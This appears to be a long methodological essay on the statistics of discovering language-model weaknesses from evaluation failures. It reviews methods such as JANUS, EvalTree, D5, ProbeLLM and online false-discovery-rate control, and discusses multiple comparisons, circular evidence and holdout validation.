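The simulations fit this explanation. Increasing the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut the share of LongBench runs with a false selection from 22.6% to 9.8%, and the share with a false confirmation from 8.4% to 3.7%. Extra decoys add little work because they need no new answers from the model. But 3.7% is still well above the 1.4% for Benjamini-Hochberg. Repantis and colleagues don't recommend a safe number of decoys, and they state that JANUS doesn't guarantee any false discovery rate. They suggest that an auditor who needs a guarantee replace the decoy step with a method based on valid p-values. Given these results, such a method seems the better choice for most evaluators anyway.

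### Real differences the audits would miss

Repantis and colleagues also simulated audits in which only one candidate property was related to the errors. The error rate was 40% for items without that property and higher for items with it. Each candidate property applied to half the items. The table shows how often JANUS confirmed the real pattern in 10,000 runs for each setting.

| Simulated audit | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 15-point difference | Difference confirmed about 80% of the time |
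|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tasks (160 items, 10 candidates) | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue (150 items, 7 candidates) | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 (115 items, 41 candidates) | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

The long chain had a lift of 57.5 points, so JANUS was very likely to find it. But if a property of the LongBench questions raised the error rate by 15 points, JANUS would miss it 96% of the time. The empty results on the public benchmarks therefore provide very little evidence about moderate weaknesses, as Repantis and colleagues acknowledge. The simulation is also fairly favourable, because half its items have the property, which makes a difference easiest to detect, while many real categories are much smaller.

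Most of the loss happens at the discovery step. In the MuSiQue setting, a real 15-point difference would pass the holdout check about two thirds of the time, but JANUS confirmed it in fewer than 10% of runs. For the holdout check alone, Repantis and colleagues give a planning formula:

holdout items ≈ (z/(δ − c))² × (p₁(1 − p₁)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π))

p₁ and p₀ are the true error rates with and without the property, δ is the difference between them, c is the 10-point minimum, and π is the share of items with the property. For an 80% chance of passing, z is 0.842. If p₀ is 40% and half the items have the property, a 20-point difference needs about 68 holdout items and a 15-point difference about 277.

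A different method couldn't have made up for so few questions. Even if an evaluator had named one property in advance and tested it on all 115 LongBench questions, without splitting them or correcting for multiple comparisons, the chance of detecting a 15-point difference would have been only about 37%. Raising that chance to 80% would have required about 340 questions.

Repantis and colleagues also point out that the rules on group size make JANUS less able to detect rare failures. They suggest larger tests or targeted sampling when a rare or protected group is the concern. Separately, the fixed 10-point minimum can exclude categories where a very accurate model fails much more often than usual. If a model gets 3% of ordinary items wrong and 9% of items in one category, it fails three times as often in that category, but the lift is only 6 points. Testing more items would make JANUS less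 likely to confirm the category, because the measured lift would settle closer to 6 points. For such models, Repantis and colleagues suggest a threshold based on the ratio of the two error rates.

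## Testing categories that were generated from the failures

An audit like JANUS can only confirm weaknesses that somebody put on its list. A language model that reads the team's 300 wrong answers can suggest others, such as questions that give a condition and later withdraw it. These suggestions are harder to test than a fixed list because the language model can easily produce hundreds of them, and it writes each one to fit the same wrong answers that the team would then count as evidence.

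### How many candidates there really were

Suppose a generator proposes 300 categories of 25 items each, and the model's true accuracy is 70% on every category. The model has a 0.6% chance of getting 11 or fewer items right (44% or less) in a given category. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one of the 300 categories scores that low is 1 − 0.994³⁰⁰, or about 84%. With the team's original 40 categories, the chance would be 21%.

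Unrelated categories are approximately independent, even if they all come from the same 1,000 items, because two random groups of 25 share fewer than one item on average. But generated descriptions often repeat each other in different words, which makes the effective number of categories smaller.

A correction can account for the number of candidate categories if the team knows it. For 300 candidates, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.05/300 = 0.00017, so a category passes with 8 or fewer correct answers instead of 9 or fewer. The chance of detecting a category with a true accuracy of 50% falls from 11% to 5%.

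Teams easily lose count of how many candidate categories they have generated. Suppose a team tries five prompts, runs each with three different numbers of clusters, and gets 20 descriptions every time. That makes 300 candidates, but the team reports only the 20 that scored lowest. If it corrects for 20, its cut-off is 0.0025, and a category passes with 10 or fewer right answers. The chance of at least one false finding among the 300 is then about 41%, instead of the intended 5%.

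Each new threshold for how closely an item must fit a description to count as a member also adds to the family, because it changes the category's score. People also discard descriptions as "too vague" after seeing that the model did fine on them, but those still belong in the family. The simplest protection is to log each description as the program produces it, along with the prompt and settings used.

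Saban gives enough detail to count some of these choices. FailureScope forms clusters from a mixture of a task's text and which models fail on it, and Saban tried six mixtures. These produced 90 clusters in total, and the main results use the 25 from one mixture. Saban says the choice was based on the silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated clusters are. But the paper reports the scores for all six mixtures, and three of the others scored higher than the one chosen.

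### Why correction can't repair circular evidence

Even with a complete log, the failures used to generate a category are not independent evidence for it. Suppose the generator reads all 300 failures and finds 25 that share some incidental feature, which none of the 700 correctly answered items has. The usual calculation gives a p-value of 0.3²⁵, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, which would remain below 0.0001 after a Bonferroni correction for a billion candidates. This p-value is meaningless because the calculation assumes that the marks had no influence on which items belong to the category, and here they determined it completely.

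The distortion is smaller when the generator reads only some of the failures, but it can still account for an entire deficit. Suppose the generator reads 50 failures and writes a description that fits ten of them. The description also fits 15 unseen items, and the model got 11 of those right. The model's score on all 25 items is 44%, with a p-value of 0.006. Its score on the 15 unseen items is 73%, close to its 74% (700/950) on all unseen items. The apparent weakness therefore comes from the ten failures used to write the description.

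Zeng and colleagues tested one such method, TextDiff, to compare it with EvalTree. GPT-4o reads 50 questions that the tested model got wrong and 50 that it got right, then lists 20 possible weaknesses. A second model finds the questions that match each description in the full set of 4,000 from which the 100 came, and the method keeps the descriptions with the lowest accuracy. On separate mathematics questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ten of these supposed weaknesses ranged from 11% to 60%. Because the 100 questions were a small part of the full set, reusing them probably distorted the results only slightly, but it would distort them much more in a test the size of the team's.

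### EvalTree's uncorrected tests

EvalTree itself avoids the circularity, because it forms its categories without using the tested model's results. It builds a tree of skills in four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini reads each question with its correct solution and names the skill needed.
2. Another model converts each skill name into a list of numbers, so that similar skills have similar numbers.
3. A clustering program divides the questions into between 2 and 10 groups, then divides each group again, until it reaches single questions.
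4. GPT-4o mini describes each group by summarizing the descriptions of its subgroups.

Two of the benchmarks had no worked solutions, so Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini's answers instead. If GPT-4o mini were also the model being tested, its mistakes could affect the categories.

EvalTree then runs a binomial test on every group to check whether the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold τ at the 5% level. It reports a group of at least 5 questions if accuracy is significantly below τ on the group and on each of its direct subgroups with 20 or more questions. The subgroup condition keeps the method from reporting "algebra" when the model is weak only at abstract algebra. After reporting a group, EvalTree doesn't search inside it for further weaknesses.

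The number of groups is still a problem. If a tree divided the team's 1,000 items in half at every step, it would have 255 groups of at least five items. The smallest 128 of these would have 7 or 8 items each. With τ at 70% and no real weakness anywhere, these 128 groups alone would produce 1.9 false flags on average, and 85% of tests would have at least one. The subgroup condition wouldn't help, because groups this small have no subgroups of 20.

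Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that "we do not correct the tests for multiple comparisons" and say they incorporate any adjustment into the choice of τ. A lower τ reduces the number of flags by changing the claim being tested, for example from a category being below 70% to it being below 60%. Each test still has up to a 5% chance of a false finding for the new claim.

The team's 40 categories show the difference. With τ at 60%, a category of 25 is flagged if 10 or fewer are right. If every category had a true accuracy of 70%, the chance of any being flagged would be about 7%, which looks like a successful correction. But if every category had a true accuracy of exactly 60%, at least one would be flagged 75% of the time, and any claim that a flagged category was below 60% would be false.

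Changing τ also affects large groups more than small ones. A group of 8 items is flagged if 2 or fewer are right, whether τ is 70% or 60%. In the tree of 1,000 items, lowering τ from 70% to 60% would reduce the chance of a false flag among the smallest groups only from 85% to 72%. The effect is much larger for a category of 200 items with a true accuracy of 60%. A test against 70%, with the Bonferroni correction for 40 categories, would detect its 10-point deficit a little under half the time. An uncorrected test against 60% would flag it less than 5% of the time, even if the team would find a 10-point deficit useful to know about. The team should set τ at the level of accuracy that matters for its decision, and correct for the number of groups separately.

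### How well EvalTree's weaknesses held up

EvalTree's separate test set is a safeguard. Zeng and colleagues found weaknesses on 4,000 questions from the MATH benchmark and measured accuracy on another 1,000. They did the same with WildChat, a collection of real requests to chatbots, using 8,000 conversations for the first step and 2,000 for the second. When they sorted test questions into the tree, accuracy in the flagged groups was generally below τ. This is good evidence that the flagged groups are harder on the whole, but it doesn't confirm that each one is.

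Their comparison with other methods is less reliable because it used the test data to help choose the threshold τ. For each minimum number of weaknesses, the curves show the lowest test-set accuracy that any value of τ achieved, which is subject to the winner's curse. If ten thresholds gave independent lists with a true accuracy of 60% and a standard error of 3 points, the lowest would average about 55%. Real lists overlap, so the bias would be smaller. All three methods in the comparison benefit from this bias, but a method that produces more distinct lists benefits more. Choosing τ on the first set of questions and using the second set once would have avoided the problem.

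Zeng and colleagues also planted weaknesses to see whether the methods could recover them. They wrote ten descriptions for each benchmark, such as solving probability problems with geometry, and simulated a model's marks. The chance of a right answer was:

0.7 × dᵐ

Here m is the number of planted weaknesses that the question involves, and d was 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5. A question with one planted weakness had a 14%, 28% or 35% chance of a right answer, compared with 70% for a question with none. Each method's score combined how much of its list was correct and how much of the planted list it covered. For most list sizes, EvalTree scored higher than either of the other methods did at any size.

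That strongly supports using the tree to describe large weaknesses at the right level of detail. It is little evidence about a 10-point deficit, since even the mildest setting halved the chance of a right answer. The simulated model had a weakness in all three settings, so the trial also doesn't measure how often EvalTree reports weaknesses when there are none. A run with d = 1 would have measured that.

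A weakness that also appears on new items can still come from the grading. EvalTree found that GPT-4 ranked well below two much weaker models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, on Chatbot Arena requests about inclusive and ethical communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied with them.

### Proposing on one half and testing on the other

The standard remedy for circularity is a holdout set. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents D5, an early system that uses one. D5 is designed to find differences between any two collections of text, which could be the questions a model got wrong and those it got right.

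D5 divides each collection into an exploration half and a validation half. GPT-3 receives samples from the exploration half, along with a statement of what the user wants to know, and generates up to 60 descriptions. A smaller model then classifies which exploration texts fit each description, and the system keeps descriptions that fit texts in one collection more often than in the other, with a p-value below 0.001. This filter uses the same half that the descriptions came from, so it can only produce a shortlist.

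The system produced 3,296 "discoveries" on 675 problems. Checking one properly meant paying people to judge whether texts fit it, so Zhong and colleagues hand-picked 21 that were relevant, easy to judge and likely to pass. They tested each on fewer than 200 texts from the validation halves. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 10%, 13 passed and eight failed. Because the selection favoured discoveries that were likely to pass, we can't use this result to estimate how many of the other 3,275 are true.

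Across five of the 13 survivors, the average gap between the two collections also shrank, from 25 points on the exploration half to 11 on the validation half. The likely reason is that a model judged the exploration texts and people judged the validation texts. The winner's curse is probably not the cause, because the exploration halves typically had thousands of texts and therefore little sampling noise. A team that lets a language model decide which items fit a description should have people check a sample.

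In one comparison, Zhong and colleagues used two models they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the first on a dataset called MNLI and the second on SNLI. Informal language was more common in the questions that only the SNLI model got right. They explain this by suggesting that MNLI's more varied training text helped its model with informal language, but this would produce the opposite pattern. The test supports a difference between the two sets of questions, but not any explanation of its cause.

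### Comparing a model before and after a change

A more recent system applies the same design to side effects of changing a model. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare a model's answers before and after the change:

1. They sort prompts into groups by topic and get answers from both versions of the model.
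2. They split each group by prompt, so that answers to one prompt never appear on both sides.
3. GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each version on one side of the split and describes how the versions differ.
4. Another language model, the scorer, reads the description and one answer from the other side, without knowing which version wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer matches the description of the original version.
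5. A rank test checks whether answers from the original version tend to get higher ratings, and a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5% covers all the descriptions from one collection of prompts.

They measure each description's strength by its AUC, the probability that the scorer gives a higher rating to a random answer from the original model than to one from the changed model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

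Pope and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on written-out reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, edited ten facts directly in Llama 3 8B, and made Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter. The table shows the results, averaged over three runs, for a set of prompts about 135 attitudes and personality traits.

| Change to the model | Descriptions validated, out of 135 | Ratings per description | Average AUC of validated descriptions |
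|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 108 | 120 | 0.74 |
| Fact editing | 41 | 200 | 0.63 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 400 | – |

GPT-5 also wrote 135 descriptions of differences for the third model. Reassuringly, none passed, even though they had the most ratings per description. On a different collection, where the model had to complete sentences from Wikipedia, an average of 10 out of 50 descriptions passed. Most described vaguer and less accurate completions, and the differences were small, with an average AUC of 0.59.

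The three counts don't directly measure how much each model changed, because they also depend on the number of ratings and on the other descriptions in the family. The only description to pass would need an AUC of about 0.68 with 120 ratings, or about 0.60 with 400. When 108 descriptions pass, the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off rises to 4%, and an AUC of 0.59 is enough even with 120 ratings.

The number of validated descriptions also depends on the scorer. When Pope and colleagues replaced it, the average number of validated descriptions of the edited model across three collections of prompts dropped from 29 to 14 with one alternative and to 17 with another. All three scorers still ranked the changes in the same order.

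### What a validated description means

In this system, "validated" means that the scorer could use the description to tell the two versions apart on new prompts more often than chance would explain. Pope and colleagues say that a validated description can still contain inaccurate clauses. GPT-5 tends to combine several differences in one description, such as tone, digressions and a willingness to endorse harmful statements. If only the tone differs, the scorer may still tell the versions apart, and the whole description would count as validated.

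Their experiment with planted differences shows how often this matters. They told one copy of a Google Gemini model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as someone interested in acquiring wealth. They did this for 36 personas, with four runs each, and looked for the difference using prompts about the other 35. About 34.6 out of 35 descriptions passed validation, but only about 65% of the sets of prompts led to a description that named the planted persona. A language model judged whether the descriptions named the persona, and its verdicts agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with each other.

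The remaining descriptions mostly named related but less specific traits, and their average AUC was still 0.90. So a description can pass a well-designed test and still miss the best account of the difference. In every run, at least one description named the right persona, which suggests reading the validated descriptions together instead of relying on a single one. The system has a language model summarize them, but it doesn't statistically test the themes in that summary.

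A validated difference is also not necessarily a weakness. In some descriptions, the reasoning-trained model stays on topic and rejects harm more consistently. To claim a weakness, the team would have to grade the answers and compare accuracy on the items that fit the description against a standard.

### Groups that contain only failures

ProbeLLM writes new questions, tests the model on them, and puts more of its effort where the model has been failing. It then clusters only the failed questions. To describe a cluster, a language model reads a few typical failures and some atypical ones, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. These pairs help show where the problem stops.

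Huang and colleagues judge the clusters by how many failures remain ungrouped, how even the cluster sizes are, how stable the clusters are under other settings, and how coherent and useful people find them. These measures can show that the groups are tidy and readable, but not whether the model does worse on questions that fit a cluster's description than on other questions. A binomial test on a cluster couldn't show this either, because the cluster contains only failures and its accuracy is therefore always zero.

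The number of clusters is also hard to interpret. Across 12 models, it correlated with the error rate at 0.86, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that weaker models have more diverse failures. But a model with more failures also gives the clustering program more questions to group, so the count could rise even if the failures had no pattern. ProbeLLM's error rates need similar care because it searches for failures. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, got 86% wrong in a search that began from MMLU questions. To test any one description fairly, researchers would need new questions that fit it, written without steering toward the model's mistakes.

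FailureScope groups 1,253 tasks by which of 18 models fail on them, and Saban tests the clustering as a whole against chance. Saban shuffled each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times, which kept each model's pass rate but broke any tendency for models to fail on the same tasks. The real data had a silhouette score of 0.14, the shuffled data averaged −0.085, and no shuffle matched the real score.

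The test is weaker than it looks because every shuffle kept the cluster labels that the program had fitted to the real results. Even clusters fitted to pure noise would fit that noise better than a shuffled version of it. A fairer test would form new clusters after each shuffle, but Saban thought this would take too much computation. Missing data may also have contributed, because about 55% of the results were missing and Saban filled each gap with the model's average. Tasks from the same incomplete benchmarks therefore share a set of identical values, and shuffling breaks up that pattern.

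FailureScope's better evidence comes from leaving out one model at a time. Saban formed the clusters from 17 models and predicted which clusters the remaining model would fail on. Copying the most similar model's results gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote. Since the held-out model's results played no part in forming the clusters, this supports the view that some failures occur together across models.

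It doesn't confirm any particular cluster, including the earlier group of 10 dialogue tasks on which only DeepSeek's model succeeded. The program groups tasks by which models fail on them, so it put those 10 together partly because the models differed sharply on them. Ten is also the minimum cluster size in the settings for the main set of tasks. Saban is right to call the group a hypothesis.

### Labelling every item for the stated concept

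A cluster of failures can mislead even when its description is accurate. Suppose 60 of the team's items involve unit conversion, and the model gets 42 of them right (70%). A clustering program that sees only the failures groups the other 18, and a language model correctly describes them as unit conversions. A reader would conclude that the model can't convert units, when it does so as well as it does anything else. The cluster is *incomplete* because it contains only the unit-conversion items that the model got wrong.

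People, like language models, have to make this jump from a group of examples to a general claim. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a controlled experiment with 15 participants. The researchers showed them 40 groups of images from two programs that search for groups with many errors, and asked where an object-detection model did badly. The programs helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but participants also had difficulty forming hypotheses. The study is small and covers only one type of model, but it shows why an evaluator should test the written description of a cluster as well as the cluster itself.

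The remedy is to find all the items that fit the sentence:

1. Write the description as a rule, with examples of what it includes and excludes.
2. Hide the tested model's answers and marks.
3. Have people or a language model decide for every item whether it fits the rule.
4. Reveal the marks and calculate the accuracy on all the items that fit.

Hiding the marks matters most for borderline items. Suppose 40 of the 60 unit-conversion items are clear cases, with 28 right, and 20 are borderline, with 14 right. Someone who can see the marks may include the six borderline failures but exclude the 14 borderline successes. The score would then fall from 70% to 28/46, or 61%, and the 9-point deficit would be due entirely to biased labeling.

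Zeng and colleagues use this kind of labelling to measure accuracy on their test set. They give GPT-4o mini a question, its correct solution and the description of a skill, but not the tested model's answer, and it outputs yes or no. A labelling model will make mistakes, which usually hide weaknesses rather than create false ones. If a category has a true accuracy of 50% but a fifth of the items labelled as members are ordinary ones, its measured accuracy will be about 54%.

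Complete labels solve the problem of missing successes, but they don't make the original failures independent evidence. The team should still exclude every item the generator read or, better, apply the same rule to a holdout set.

### Candidates that arrive one at a time

A generator may produce a new category every few days, and the team may want to act on one before seeing the next. Alpha-investing, an *online* false discovery method, lets the team do so.

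Another is LORD, which Javanmard and Montanari (2018) describe in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*. It divides an error allowance over future tests in shares that get smaller, and starts a new series of shares after each finding. In a later version of the method, the cut-off for test t is:

w₀γ(t) + (α − w₀)γ(t − t₁) + α × (γ(t − t₂) + γ(t − t₃) + …)

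α is the permitted false discovery rate, w₀ is the part of it available at the start, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the positions of earlier findings. The shares γ(1), γ(2), … add up to 1, and terms for findings that haven't happened yet are left out.

Suppose the team sets α at 5% and w₀ at 2.5%, and uses γ(k) = 1/(k(k + 1)), so the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. The first three cut-offs are 1.25%, 0.42% and 0.21%. If the third candidate passes, the fourth cut-off is 0.025/20 + 0.025/2, or about 1.4%. If it doesn't, the fourth cut-off is 0.125%.

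The order of testing therefore affects power. With 200 new items per candidate, a category with a 10-point deficit would pass about three quarters of the time if tested first, but only about half the time if tested third after the first two candidates fail. The team should start with the categories that matter most to users.

LORD's standard guarantee on the false discovery rate requires independent p-values, so each candidate category should be tested on its own new items. A p-value computed from the failures that suggested the category is invalid, and LORD does not correct it. Candidates without significant results also have to be counted, because testing them uses up part of the error allowance.

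Pope and colleagues use a related method called SAFFRON while their system runs. It uses the number of large p-values to estimate how many of the tested descriptions are false, and only tests with large p-values use up its error allowance. They still apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the final list. After every ten descriptions that pass, a language model summarizes the themes so far and prompts the generator to look for something else. In a separate trial with a different scorer, turning off these prompts let slightly more descriptions pass but made them more repetitive. Without such prompts, a generator tends to keep finding the easiest differences.

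### Guarantees for a whole class of groups

If new items are too expensive, the team can instead declare in advance every group it might report, and use bounds that hold for all of them at once. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) develops this approach, using the bootstrap to bound how much a model's performance on each group differs from a chosen standard, over a very large or even infinite class of groups. An auditor can use the bounds to flag groups where the model does badly and certify others where it does well enough.

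The bound for a group is valid no matter how the auditor picks that group from the class, as with the intervals that hold for all 40 categories. For example, a language model may read every failure and choose the worst-looking group.

For example, the team could give each item 30 yes-or-no labels before running the model, such as "contains a table" or "needs a unit conversion". It could then declare all groups defined by one or two labels. One label gives 60 groups (a yes and a no for each label) and two labels give 1,740, for a total of 1,800.

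Correcting for the number of groups tested widens the intervals. For a group of 250 items with an accuracy near 70%, an uncorrected 95% interval is about 6 points either side of the score. A Bonferroni correction for 1,800 groups makes it about 12 points. The bootstrap can give somewhat narrower intervals because it accounts for the overlap between groups. For a group of 25 items, the corrected margin would be nearly 40 points, and the bootstrap is unreliable for right-or-wrong marks in groups that small.

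The class also can't include every possible set of items, because one of those sets is exactly the 300 failures, and no useful bound could cover it. If the generator suggests "questions that give a condition and later withdraw it" and none of the 30 labels captures that, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the team would have to test the suggestion on new items.
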